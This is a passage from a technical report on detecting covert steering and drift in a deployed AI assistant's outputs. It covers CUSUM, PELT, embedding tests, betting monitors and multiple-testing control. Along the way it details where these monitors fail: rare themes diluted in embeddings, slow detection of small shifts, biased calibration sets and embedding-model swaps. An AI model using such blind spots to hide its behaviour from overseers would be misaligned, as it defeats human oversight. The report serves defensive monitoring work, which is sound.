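Dividing all the weights by their total turns them back into probabilities. If the theme's rate has been stable for a month and then jumps, the long runs predict the new counts badly, and the probability moves to short runs within a few hours. The operator can raise the alarm when, say, the total probability of runs shorter than six hours exceeds 95%. The method detects both rises and falls and learns the normal rate as it goes. But it gives no direct control over the average run length, so the operator has to choose the threshold by testing the method on normal traffic. It also needs a prior distribution for the theme's rate.

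| Method | What the operator has to specify | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Normal rate and one new rate | One number |
| Parallel CUSUMs | Normal rate and several new rates | One number for each new rate |
| GLR | Normal rate | All past counts, a window of them, or a few candidates with Poisson-FOCuS |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | Normal rate and one new rate | One number |
| Bayesian online detection | Prior for the rates and chance of a change | A probability and an estimate for each run length |

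None of these methods needs much computation or storage for a single hourly count. Storage begins to matter when an operator watches thousands of themes in hundreds of segments every minute. For most operators, a few parallel CUSUMs or Poisson-FOCuS would be the best choice, since both work without a good guess about the size of the shift. More specialized versions include the CUSUM with privacy noise in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) and the betting-based detectors in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026).

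### Dating the change afterwards

After an alarm, the operator wants to know when the change began, so that it can check for a prompt edit, release or routing change at that time. A first estimate is the hour after the CUSUM was last at zero, which is the third hour in the example. But small shifts are hard to date. If the rate changed to 15 mentions an hour during one of the six hours, and each hour was equally likely beforehand, the probability is only 43% for the third hour and 37% for the second. A tenfold jump is much easier to date. Mentions in the sample then come every 36 seconds instead of every six minutes, so their timestamps usually locate the change to within a few minutes.

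Offline methods analyse the whole record, including the data after the alarm, and can find several changes. They divide the record into stretches, fit a constant rate to each, and look for the division with the lowest total error plus a fixed penalty for each changepoint. Without the penalty, the best fit would put a changepoint between almost every pair of consecutive hours.

PELT, which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced, finds the best division exactly. It works forward through the record. For each hour s, it finds the lowest possible cost F(s) of everything up to s by trying each earlier hour t as the last changepoint:

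F(s) = the minimum over t of [F(t) + cost of the stretch from t + 1 to s + penalty]

PELT saves time by permanently dropping any t that can no longer be the best last changepoint. If changes occur regularly throughout the record, computing time grows in proportion to the record's length. In the worst case, PELT drops nothing and the time grows with the square of the length. A theme that changes once a year is closer to the worst case, but even the worst case takes only about 260,000 comparisons for a month of hourly counts. Binary segmentation, an older method, is usually faster but can miss the best division.

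PELT splits ordinary variation into false changes when the penalty is too low and merges real changes when it is too high. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) mentions an extension of PELT that covers a range of penalties. An operator can use it to see which changepoints persist as the penalty rises, and check those against the deployment record first. If a staged rollout causes a gradual rise, PELT divides it into several changes, and only the first marks the start.

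A single date can also mislead if the deployment record is crowded. At a company that makes 40 changes a day, a six-hour window contains about ten. A safer estimate is a confidence set, a list of hours that contains the true changepoint with a stated probability. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) describes how to calculate one after an alarm from any detector. The method tests each hour up to the alarm as a possible changepoint and keeps the ones it cannot reject. The stated probability applies only if the alarm was real, because after a false alarm the true changepoint is still in the future and no list of past hours can contain it.

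That method needs a model of normal counts. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026), by the same two researchers, removes this requirement. Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal changepoint localization*, also remove it for offline analysis and report precise results on images and text. Their method assumes that the order of the data carries no information within the period before the change or within the period after it. Hourly counts with a daily cycle violate this assumption, so the operator would first have to adjust them for the time of day.

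With such a list, the operator can find the edits that fall inside it and reverse or ablate them one at a time. This might have saved Anthropic days in August 2025, when the load change and the jump in complaints happened on the same day.

### Dependence between conversations

Most of the calculations above assume that mentions are independent. In June 2026, Yao Xie, a statistician at Georgia Tech who co-wrote two of the surveys cited here, argued that this assumption is the wrong starting point for language models. Xie proposed treating the stream of interactions as a dependent process. The monitor scores each interaction, for example by whether the response raised a theme, and looks for a change in the distribution of that score given everything that came before.

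Ignoring dependence mainly causes false alarms. Suppose that related conversations raise the variance of the hourly count to 1.4 times its mean. The CUSUM with a limit of 7.3 then gives a false alarm about every 900 hours instead of every 8,300. If high counts also persist from one hour to the next, as they do when a news story holds people's interest, false alarms become even more frequent because the CUSUM adds up the excess from each hour.

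The CUSUM needs only a small modification. As Xie, Zou and colleagues explain, the operator replaces each likelihood ratio with a conditional one, which compares how likely the new count is under f₁ and f₀ given the earlier counts. Suppose half of any excess normally carries over to the next hour. After an hour with 14 mentions, the operator expects 12 instead of 10 if there has been no change, and 18 instead of 15 if there has. Another 14 mentions now lower the CUSUM by 0.32, whereas they would raise it by 0.68 if the operator treated the counts as independent. Under certain conditions, the delay rule still holds, with the long-run average of the conditional evidence in place of D.

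This protection reduces sensitivity somewhat. If steering raises the rate to 15 and keeps it there, the model predicts 12.5 mentions from the previous hour's count and so counts half of the excess as normal carry-over. The operator should therefore estimate the carry-over from a frozen baseline period, so that the model is not fitted to data affected by the steering.

Dependence is a greater problem for monitors that follow one conversation at a time. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested several detectors on conversations in which answer quality could suddenly change. In one experiment, no configuration caught more than 6.7% of the changes. In another, quality declined from the first turn even in the conversations meant to represent normal behaviour, so there was no stable period to compare with. Replacing one of the detectors with a CUSUM did not change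 the conclusions. In a later check on artificial data, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline from the first 30 turns caught nearly all of the larger shifts within three turns, and 45% of the smaller ones.

A count across all conversations largely avoids this problem because some conversations are always beginning while others are ending, so the mixture stays fairly stable. If the sample holds at most one response per conversation, the main remaining dependence comes from many people reacting to the same event. Xie's argument is therefore most relevant to assistants that work for hours on one task, where a single history can contain hundreds of responses. Xie outlines a framework but does not test it on real traffic, so it is still unknown how much it would improve on a well-calibrated chart of hourly counts.

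## Monitoring embeddings and finding a theme nobody listed

Control charts and changepoint methods work on counts, so the operator has to know what to count. With embeddings, the operator can instead run a two-sample test, which checks whether this hour's embeddings and a baseline batch come from the same distribution. The test needs no list of themes, but it works poorly when a theme affects only a tiny share of the responses.

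### Three ways to compare two batches

The simplest comparison is to average the embeddings in each batch, coordinate by coordinate, and measure the distance between the two means. Even two batches of ordinary traffic have different means, so the operator also needs to know how large a distance chance can produce. The operator usually finds this with a permutation test, which *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) describes step by step. Software pools the two batches, splits the pool at random into two new batches, and measures the distance between their means. It repeats this thousands of times, and the operator sets the alarm threshold at a high percentile of the resulting distances.

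That threshold is too low for an assistant's traffic because shuffling reproduces only chance variation. An operator would do better to set the threshold from the distances between ordinary hours in the baseline, matched by time of day and day of the week.

Two batches can also differ while their means stay equal. If a faulty update makes half the answers more formal and the other half more casual, the mean may not move at all. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such changes. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. The most popular one is the Gaussian kernel:

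k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / γ²)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two embeddings, and the bandwidth γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. A common choice for γ is the median distance between pairs of points in the data. Unrelated embeddings of length 1 are typically about 1.41 apart, so this choice gives them a similarity of about 0.37. Two responses 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.88.

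*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate, which in words is:

MMD² = average k within the old batch + average k within the new batch − 2 × average k between the batches

The averages within each batch leave out the comparison of each response with itself. If both batches come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the new responses resemble one another more than they resemble the old ones, the result is positive. Two batches of 100,000 responses require about 20 billion comparisons, which a single graphics processor can finish in well under an hour.

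A third method trains a classifier to tell old responses from new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Label every old response 0 and every new response 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test responses.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, the expected result if the batches do not differ. With n test responses, chance typically moves the accuracy by 50/√n percentage points.

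This method also helps to explain the difference it finds. The operator can read the responses that the classifier is most confident are new and see what they have in common, whereas an MMD of 0.003 doesn't show what the new responses are about.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested their method on papers from a machine-learning conference. Using test sets of 138 to 394 papers, a small neural network distinguished every pair of subject categories in every trial. Depending on the pair, the full version of MMD succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials, and a faster version that makes far fewer comparisons succeeded in 24% to 97%. These cases were easy in one respect, because each batch came entirely from a different category. In the running example, by contrast, 99.9% of responses still don't mention the theme after a tenfold jump.

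### How a rare theme disappears in the average

In a set of 100,000 response embeddings of length 1, with equal spread in each of 1,000 dimensions, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. Each coordinate's average over all 100,000 embeddings has a standard deviation of 0.0001. If steering moves 100 of the responses (0.1%) by a distance of 1 in the same direction, the overall mean moves by 0.001. An operator who knows the baseline mean precisely and looks along the right direction finds a shift of 10 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

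An operator who doesn't know the direction of the shift has to use the overall distance between the means, which combines the squared deviations in all 1,000 dimensions. If each squared deviation is divided by its normal average, the total in a normal hour is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The steering adds 10², or 100, which is only 2.2 standard deviations. An alarm set at that level would go off falsely about every three days and still miss the steering about half the time. If the baseline is just one other hour's sample, the baseline's own sampling error reduces the shift to about 1.1 standard deviations.

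A more sophisticated distance does not solve this. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) compares the distance between means with Gaussian MMD and with energy distance, which uses the plain distances between pairs of points. It proves that all three have the same power in high dimensions when the batches differ only in their means and the bandwidth is large enough. If the spread is equal in every dimension, no test can reliably do better against a shift of this size in an unknown direction.

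In earlier simulations, Reddi and colleagues shifted the mean by a fixed amount along one direction and added more and more dimensions of pure noise. The power of MMD fell for every bandwidth they tried. In some experiments before theirs, researchers had shifted every dimension they added, which made the shift easier to detect as the number of dimensions grew and suggested that such tests cope well with many dimensions.

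Dilution also weakens the classifier method. Suppose the operator holds back half of the old batch and half of the new one, for a total of 100,000 test responses. After a tenfold jump, about 50 of the new test responses contain the theme, compared with 5 of the old. Even a classifier that recognized the theme perfectly would have to guess on everything else, so its accuracy would be about 50.02%. Chance alone moves the accuracy by 0.16 percentage points. The operator should look instead at the 55 responses that the classifier classifies with the most confidence. If 50 of them are new, that is overwhelming evidence that the batches differ, though it may be difficult to train a classifier to find so few examples among 100,000.

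Knowing the direction of the shift matters much more than the choice of distance. An operator can learn the direction from the data, but this takes time. In the first hour after the change, the difference between the new mean and the baseline mean is mostly noise, but it points slightly towards the steering. The second hour's shift, measured along that line, is about 3 standard deviations. After ten hours of learning, the estimate is accurate enough that each further hour shows a shift of about 7 standard deviations. The operator must use different responses for learning and measuring, since any batch looks unusual along a direction chosen to fit it.

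The other remedy is to test within clusters. Suppose all 100 steered responses fall into one cluster of 1,000. They then make up 10% of the cluster instead of 0.1% of the sample, and the overall distance shifts by more than 200 standard deviations. The operator has to test 100 such clusters instead of one sample, but that requires only a slightly higher limit.

This works only if the clusters group the steered responses together. Clusters based on the user's request would scatter them when steering is broad. If 100 steered responses are spread evenly over 100 clusters, each cluster contains only one, which is too few for any test to detect. The operator should therefore cluster by what the assistant brought up, as in the modified version of Clio.

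A very narrow kernel is a partial exception to the result about distances. It gives weight almost entirely to pairs of responses that are close together, so a tight new cluster could raise MMD even if the overall mean barely moves. But real traffic already contains many near-identical responses, because thousands of people ask the same questions, and the number of these responses varies from hour to hour.

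The calculation is optimistic, partly because a distance of 1 is a large movement for an embedding of length 1. If the steering adds only a sentence to a long answer and moves the embedding by 0.2, the shift along the right direction falls from 10 standard deviations to 2, and the shift in the overall distance falls to less than 0.1. Embedding each paragraph separately would reduce this loss.

Real embeddings also vary more in some dimensions than in others. If all the variation were in 100 of the 1,000 dimensions, the original shift in the overall distance would be about 0.7 standard deviations instead of 2.2. Rescaling the dimensions so that they vary equally can help, especially if the steering moves responses along a direction where they normally vary little.

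Ordinary changes in what people ask about are a bigger problem. If 1% of the traffic moves from one subject to another a distance of 1 away, the mean embedding moves ten times as far as it does under the steering, and pooling several hours of data does not remove this shift.

Once someone has named the theme, counting its mentions is far more sensitive than monitoring embeddings. If the classifier is accurate, a rise from 10 mentions to 100 is more than 28 standard deviations. Embeddings are most useful for suggesting which themes to count.

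### Word-frequency curves

A cheaper way to monitor text without a list of themes is to track the shape of its word frequencies. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, collected text from six language models in April 2026 or earlier, covering news, biomedicine, law, code and social media. They ranked the tokens by how often they occurred and fitted this curve, where f(r) is the frequency of the token with rank r:

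f(r) = C / (r + q)ˢ

The parameter q flattens the curve for the most common tokens, s controls how quickly frequency falls further down the ranking, and C sets the scale. The curve explained more than 94% of the variation in 34 of 36 fits. The parameters differed measurably between models. With all subjects combined, q ranged from 1.63 for Mistral Large to 3.69 for GPT-5.1, and the uncertainty in each estimate was only 0.03 to 0.10.

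Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin suggest fitting q and s to a rolling window of recent outputs and raising an alarm when the fitted values move away from a reference. They did not test this on drift, and they list it among applications that still need "empirical validation before operational deployment".

The method's main attraction is that it takes little compute. A related scoring tool in the same paper took about 2.6 microseconds per token on an ordinary processor. At that speed, the hourly sample would take a little over four minutes if each response had 1,000 tokens.

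But the curve is unlikely to reveal a rare theme. If "goblin" goes from 10 mentions to 100 among 100 million tokens, the fitted parameters will hardly change. The curve also doesn't record which word holds which rank, so one word could replace another without changing it. The subject of the text affected the curve more than the model did. The curve for news written by GPT-5.1 was closer to the curve for news written by the small model Qwen 2.5 7B than to the curve for GPT-5.1's own code. A surge in programming questions could therefore trigger an alarm while steering went unnoticed. The method seems better suited to gross faults, such as the meaningless words that Grok produced in August 2026.

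### Monitoring by betting

The tests above compare two fixed batches. An operator who runs one every hour and keeps adjusting what it tests for can easily lose control of the false-alarm rate. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a method that allows such adjustments. It treats monitoring as a series of bets that something has changed, with no expected profit if nothing has.

The monitor starts with a calibration set, a small collection of normal examples that it never uses for learning. It then repeats five steps:

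1. **Guess what has changed.** The monitor looks through past observations for the moment at which their average embedding seems to have shifted most. It trains a classifier to tell the observations before that moment from those after it. The classifier gives any text a score between 0 and 1, with high scores for text that resembles the later group.
2. **Bet on the next observation.** The monitor stakes a fraction λ of its wealth on the next observation scoring higher than normal text. In the experiments, λ was 0.5.
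3. **Compare with the calibration set.** When the observation arrives, the monitor subtracts the average score of the calibration examples from the observation's score. The difference, rₜ, is the return on the bet.
4. **Update the wealth.** A positive return increases the wealth, and a negative one reduces it.
5. **Check the threshold.** The monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches a chosen level A. Otherwise it revises its guess and continues.

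The wealth M starts at zero and follows this recursion:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (1 + λrₜ)

The 1 is a new unit of money added at each observation, in case the change begins there. This is the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion with the outcome of a bet in place of the likelihood ratio. The table shows the recursion for five invented observations.

| Observation | Its score | Average calibration score | Factor 1 + 0.5rₜ | Wealth |
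|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 5.30 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 8.19 |

The calibration score varies because the monitor keeps updating its classifier. If the factor were 1.2 every time, the wealth would pass 1,000 at the 29th observation.

The threshold controls the average run length because the bets bring no expected profit when nothing has changed. A new observation then scores the same on average as any other normal text, so the factor averages 1 and the wealth grows, on average, only by the one unit added at each step. When the monitor stops, its expected wealth is therefore at most the expected number of observations so far. If it stops only when its wealth reaches 1,000, the expected number of observations must be at least 1,000.

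The argument still holds if the monitor changes its guess at every step, as long as it makes each guess before receiving the observation it bets on. A gambler facing a fair coin gains nothing by switching between heads and tails. The guess can come from a classifier, a language model or a member of staff.

The argument comes from *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022). A non-negative running score is an e-detector if, when there has been no change, its expected value is at most the expected number of observations so far, no matter when one stops. The paper's guarantee does not require independent data or a known distribution, as long as each bet is fair given everything that came before.

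Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points margin in each game from 2010 to 2018. They defined normal as an average margin of −1 or worse. Their only assumption about the size of the margins was that none exceeded 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons, the detector raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

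A detector with an average run length of 1,000 can still raise a false alarm early. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also shows that, for its own version of the method with a threshold of A, the probability of a false alarm in the first m observations is at most m/A. If each observation is an hour and the threshold is 8,300, the chance of a false alarm in the first week is at most about 2%.

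Zhou and colleagues had to weaken the guarantee because an operator can only estimate the true average score of normal text from the calibration set, so some bets may be slightly favourable even when nothing has changed. They proved that, if the observations are independent, the average run length approaches or exceeds the intended minimum as the calibration set grows. In simulations, 30 calibration examples were enough in every setting they tried. With ten, false alarms were too frequent only at the highest target, an average run length of 10,000.

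### Three experiments with betting monitors

Zhou and colleagues compared monitors that learn their target with monitors whose target is fixed. One fixed monitor measured each observation's distance from the centre of the normal examples. Others measured movement along a direction the researchers defined with two written descriptions, such as "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a bird with a yellow bill". Some descriptions matched the real change, and others were unrelated to it.

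The concept monitor used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to propose yes-or-no questions, rather than learning a direction from the data as the embedding monitor did. The model first wrote key phrases for each past observation, and software grouped these into 25 topics and found the ones whose frequency had changed most. The model then turned those topics into questions and answered them for every observation. The monitor bet on up to four of the questions at a time. An ensemble averaged the wealth of the embedding and concept monitors, which preserves the guarantee because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector.

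In the first experiment, which used restaurant reviews, the researchers increased the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88% at the changepoint. Among the monitors that were not given the true direction, the concept monitor detected the change fastest and the ensemble came second. The concept monitor was only slightly slower than the monitor that had the true direction, and it quickly arrived at questions such as whether the review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor with a written description of the right theme was surprisingly slow, so naming a theme does not necessarily give a useful direction in embedding space.

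The second experiment used photographs of seabirds. In one set of streams, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%. In another, the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The ensemble detected both changes fastest, followed by the concept monitor. For the white crowns, all the learning monitors had similar delays and were clearly faster than the fixed ones. The language model sometimes generated a question about the opposite feature, a dark crown, which works equally well.

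The third experiment involved a real change at the University of California, San Francisco. Doctors in its rheumatology department use an AI system that drafts clinical notes, which they correct. The vendor updated the model on 25 February 2026 without explaining the details. The researchers compared drafts and corrections for 300 notes from the 60 days before the update with those for 190 notes from the 60 days after it. Here the embedding monitor and the ensemble detected the change fastest.

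| Monitor | Restaurant reviews | Bird photographs | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Slower than the learning monitors | Slower, except that the right description matched the embedding monitor for yellow bills | Much slower |
| Embedding | Behind concepts and ensemble | Behind both for yellow bills, close to them for white crowns | Among the two fastest |
| Concepts | Fastest | Second | Behind embedding and ensemble |
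| Ensemble | Second | Fastest | Among the two fastest |

Dilution explains much of this pattern. A question about ambiance isolates the feature that changed, so the whole rise from 52% to 88% appears in a single number. In a 384-number embedding, the same change is mixed with differences in food, price, length and style. The concept monitor does well on narrow changes because it finds the right direction and ignores most of the others.

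The update made drafts of the clinical notes shorter and better organized, and doctors had less to delete. Embeddings register all these changes together, while each of the concept monitor's questions captures only some of them. On average, the share of notes with a "yes" to questions about unnecessary content fell from 79% to 60%, a modest change for any one question. The hospital's AI staff still found the concept monitor more useful for deciding what to do, because they could read its questions. Doctors' own reports of the update matched the monitor's results.

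### Whether betting would catch steering

The changes in the reviews and photographs were between 36 and 65 percentage points. In the running example, a tenfold jump raises a theme from 0.01% of responses to 0.1%, a change of 0.09 points. The smallest experimental change was 400 times as large. The streams also contained at most 300 observations after the changepoint, and a theme in 0.1% of responses would not appear in most streams of that length. The experiments show that learning the direction speeds up detection of common changes, but they provide no evidence about rare ones.

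A small calibration set would also work very badly for a rare theme. Suppose the monitor already scores responses 1 if they mention the theme and 0 otherwise. A calibration set of thirty normal responses will almost certainly include no mention, so its average score will be 0. Each later mention then multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and nothing reduces it. At an ordinary rate of ten mentions an hour, the wealth grows almost 58-fold every hour.

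A monitor that checks 100,000 responses an hour needs a threshold of 830 million to limit false alarms to one every 8,300 hours. This one would reach that threshold in less than three hours even if the assistant didn't change. Estimating the normal rate well enough would take about a million calibration responses, which contain roughly 100 mentions. If the rate were known exactly, the same bets would detect the tenfold jump in about 20 minutes, not counting the harder task of discovering the theme.

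Cost is another obstacle to using the concept monitor on all traffic. Language-model calls cost a median of $2.26 for a stream of up to 350 restaurant reviews and $13.59 for a stream of up to 250 clinical notes. At those rates per item, an hourly sample of 100,000 responses would cost roughly $650 to $5,400. The total would probably be higher, because the monitor has to answer each new question for its whole history.

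Filtering the traffic first would help with both problems. Suppose software finds 1,000 responses an hour in which the assistant raises a subject that the user had not. A theme that normally accounts for two of these would account for 92 of 1,090 after the jump, so its share would rise from 0.2% to more than 8%. That rise is still smaller than the changes in the experiments, but much closer to them, and the language model would have about a hundredth as much to read. Nobody appears to have tested a betting monitor on filtered traffic.

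Zhou and colleagues also assume that normal observations are independent and follow the same distribution, which is untrue of an assistant's traffic. If the calibration set comes from weekday mornings, a monitor can learn to recognize evenings and win its bets every night. The operator could choose calibration examples from the same hour and weekday as the traffic being tested, but an unusual news day would still make the bets unfair.

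Shin and colleagues describe a setting that avoids part of this difficulty. A detector compares two parallel streams and signals when their distributions begin to differ. Both streams may drift, as long as they drift together. An operator has two such streams during a staged rollout, when it randomly assigns similar users to the old and new versions of the model, so news and daily rhythms affect both. Once the old version is retired, the operator has only one stream and can no longer make this comparison.

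### Replacing the embedding model

A baseline of embeddings is valid only for the embedding model that produced it. Another model may use a different number of dimensions, and even if the number is the same, the coordinates have different meanings. If the operator changes models, the old means, cluster centres, classifiers and alarm limits are useless, and comparing old embeddings with new ones makes every response appear to have changed.

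Smaller changes can be more misleading. Suppose an update to the embedding software moves every embedding by 0.001 in the same direction. Nobody would notice this in any single response, but it moves the mean as far as steering that shifts 0.1% of responses by a distance of 1 in that direction, so a test on means could not distinguish the two. Zhou and colleagues warn that a shift in the language model that answers the yes-or-no questions likewise invalidates the false-alarm guarantee, and that providers may change versions or hardware without notice.

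It is safest for the operator to run a fixed copy of the embedding model on its own servers. When it has to replace the model, it should re-embed the stored baseline texts or summaries with the new one, recalculate everything that depends on those embeddings, and run both versions side by side for a few weeks. If the operator has kept only the old embeddings, it has to collect a new baseline.

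## False alarms when thousands of themes are watched

Word counts and clustering can produce thousands of themes to watch, and each one adds false alarms. An operator that checks 5,000 themes every hour runs 120,000 tests a day. If the data are normally distributed, a count crosses an upper three-sigma limit by chance in 0.135% of tests, which makes about 162 false alarms a day. Investigating a day's false alarms at 20 minutes each would take 54 hours.

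Burkom (2003) lists a manageable number of alerts among the requirements for an algorithm used to detect biological attacks. An operator can decide how many false alarms its staff can investigate and calculate the alert limit from that number. If 5,000 themes are tested hourly, one false alarm a month means one in 3.6 million tests, which corresponds to a limit of about five standard deviations in a normal distribution.

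That limit is too low for rare themes. If every theme averages 10 mentions an hour, five standard deviations above the mean is 25.8, so the alarm would go off at 26 mentions. Poisson counts have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, so 5,000 such themes would produce about two false alarms a day. The operator would have to raise the limit to 30 mentions to reduce that to one a month.

| Alarm when the hourly count reaches | False alarms across 5,000 themes | Delay after a shift to 15 | Delay after a shift to 30 | Delay after a shift to 100 |
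|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 414 a day | 8 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 24 | 14 a day | 51 hours | 1.1 hours | 1 hour |
| 26 | 2 a day | 7 days | 1.3 hours | 1 hour |
| 30 | 1 every 33 days | 100 days | 1.9 hours | 1 hour |

With the higher trigger, a chart that judges each hour separately still detects the tenfold jump equally well, but it becomes useless for the shift to 15. Methods that accumulate evidence, such as CUSUM, are affected much less because their delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. A three-sigma limit gives each theme an average run length of about 740 hours, while limiting false alarms to one a month across 5,000 themes requires 3.6 million hours per theme. The natural logarithms of these run lengths are 6.6 and 15.1, so the shortest possible delay is about 2.3 times as long. It grows from 6 hours to 14 for the shift to 15, and from about three minutes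 to between six and seven for the tenfold jump. Charting every theme in 35 segments as well as in the whole sample would add about three more hours for the shift to 15.

The operator can divide its allowance of false alarms unequally among themes. If it gives half of the allowance to 50 sensitive themes, the shortest delay for these falls from 14 hours to about 10, while the delay for all the others rises by only about 40 minutes. *Automated, Laboratory-based System Using the Internet for Disease Outbreak Detection, the Netherlands* (Widdowson, Bosman and colleagues, 2003) describes similar priorities in a Dutch system, where a single case of hantavirus generates a signal but the threshold for a common respiratory virus is ten positive tests in a week.

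### How many alarms are real

Even at one false alarm a month, false alarms can outnumber real ones. If steering happens twice a year and the monitor catches 90% of cases, it gives 1.8 real alarms and 12 false ones a year, so about 13% of its alarms are real. If the operator tightens the limit to one false alarm a year, the share rises to about 64%.

The figure of two incidents a year is an assumption, because no operator has published a full count. It is plausible, since xAI alone had four publicly known incidents with Grok between February 2025 and August 2026. The table shows how much the share of real alarms depends on this figure.

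| Real incidents | One false alarm a day | One a month | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 0.05% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Two a year | 0.5% | 13% | 64% |
| One a month | 3% | 47% | 92% |

The stricter limit makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds little delay, so it is worth using for an alarm that wakes someone at night. People who have repeatedly checked alarms and found nothing are likely to respond slowly to the next one.

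One incident can also set off many alarms. A news story about an election may trigger alarms on two hundred related themes in the same hour, and real steering may do the same. The operator should group alarms that arrive together and count incidents rather than alarms when reporting the share that proved real and when planning staffing.

### Charts of p-values

Among 5,000 themes, some will appear twice an hour and others a thousand times, so the operator needs a common scale. One such scale is the p-value, which here is the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed if nothing has changed. The operator can chart each theme's p-value and raise the alarm when it falls to a chosen level α or below. To cover all the themes with one chart, the operator can plot the hour's smallest p-value multiplied by 5,000. This is the Bonferroni correction, which is valid however the themes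 are related to one another.

Nguyen and Wang proved two guarantees for such charts. The first makes no assumption about dependence over time:

average run length ≥ 1/(2α) + 1/2

The chance of a false alarm in the first m hours never exceeds m × α. In the worst case, that chance rises by α every hour, so a false alarm is certain by hour 1/α and comes on average at about hour 1/(2α). The average wait is at least 1/α hours, twice as long and the same as for an ordinary Shewhart chart, if the chance of a p-value of α or less in the next hour is at most α whatever has happened so far. With α at 1/720 for the combined chart, the average time between false alarms is at least 15 days, or 30 if this condition holds.

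Both guarantees require valid p-values. If the operator calculates the p-values from a Poisson distribution but the counts vary more than Poisson counts would, neither guarantee applies.

Nguyen and Wang also analyse a rule under which nobody acts until the kth alarm. The average time to the kth false alarm is at least k/(2α) + 1/2 without assumptions, or k/α under the condition. The operator can therefore multiply α by k and keep the same guarantee, but this doesn't make detection faster. For a single theme, waiting for three hours with at least 23 mentions gives a slightly lower false-alarm rate than acting on one hour with at least 24. However, it takes about 92 hours instead of 51 to detect the shift to 15, and three hours instead of one to detect the tenfold jump. The rule is useful mainly against isolated abnormal hours, such as those caused by a logging fault.

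An exponentially weighted average of p-values is not itself a valid p-value, but Nguyen and Wang show that doubling it makes it one. With a weight of 0.2 on the latest hour, the doubled average responds too slowly to sudden drift. P-values average about 0.5 before the change, so even if every later p-value is practically zero, the doubled average needs about 40 hours to fall below 1/8,300. Nguyen and Wang also allow other averages that give more influence to small values. With one of these, a single hour is enough if its p-value is about a hundredth of α, although only the weaker guarantee then applies.

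### Limiting the share of false discoveries

A strict limit on any false alarm can be wasteful when many themes change together. If an edit to the system prompt really has raised 40 themes, one mistaken addition to the list does little harm. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported themes that have not changed. In the standard procedure for controlling it, named after Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, the operator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank r at which:

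p-value at rank r ≤ q × r / 5,000

The procedure then reports the first r themes. If q, the tolerated share of false alarms, is 10%, a theme that qualifies alone needs a p-value of at most 0.00002, but if 50 themes qualify together, each needs a p-value of at most 0.001.

Controlling the false discovery rate at 10% separately for each hour still allows frequent false alarms, because in almost every hour nothing has changed. If any themes are flagged in such an hour, 100% of them are false discoveries. The 10% limit allows this to happen in up to one hour out of ten, or about 72 times in a 30-day month.

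Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm, even if no stream ever changes. A report made at that alarm contains only false detections, so the worst-case false discovery rate is 100%, however long the alarm takes to arrive. They therefore divide the error by the expected monitoring time and call the result error over patience. If it is at most α, a report made after an expected time of B hours has a false discovery rate of at most α × B.

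To achieve this, they give each stream an e-detector, such as the Shiryaev-Roberts score, and rank the scores from largest to smallest. The monitor reports the top r streams, where K is the number of streams and r is the highest rank at which:

score at rank r ≥ K / (α × r)

With 5,000 themes and α at 1/720, a theme that changes alone needs a score of 3.6 million. If 100 themes rise together, each needs only 36,000, and the shortest delay for a shift to 15 falls from 14 hours to just under 10. Steering towards South African politics could make the themes of farm attacks, land reform and apartheid rise together, so it helps to watch all three. The average run length is still at least 720 hours. If the operator reports after a week (168 hours) on average, the false discovery rate is at most 168/720, or 23%.

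The method does not require the themes to be independent, but each score must remain valid when the operator can see all the others. A developing news story breaks this condition if a rise in the first few themes predicts a rise in others.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested the method on 100 simulated streams. In the experiments with fixed changepoints, it detected more of the true changes, and did so sooner, than a CUSUM procedure adjusted to give a comparable guarantee. It also did better than applying the same Bonferroni threshold to every stream when the data were dependent counts. Methods that only detect whether any stream has changed, and not which ones, can be faster still because they add up moderate evidence from many streams.

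They also describe a version that limits the false discovery rate whenever the operator chooses to report, without dividing by time. In exchange, it may never raise an alarm, and it requires more evidence for late changes. With the weights they suggest, detecting a shift to 15 that begins after a year could take up to about 17 hours longer.

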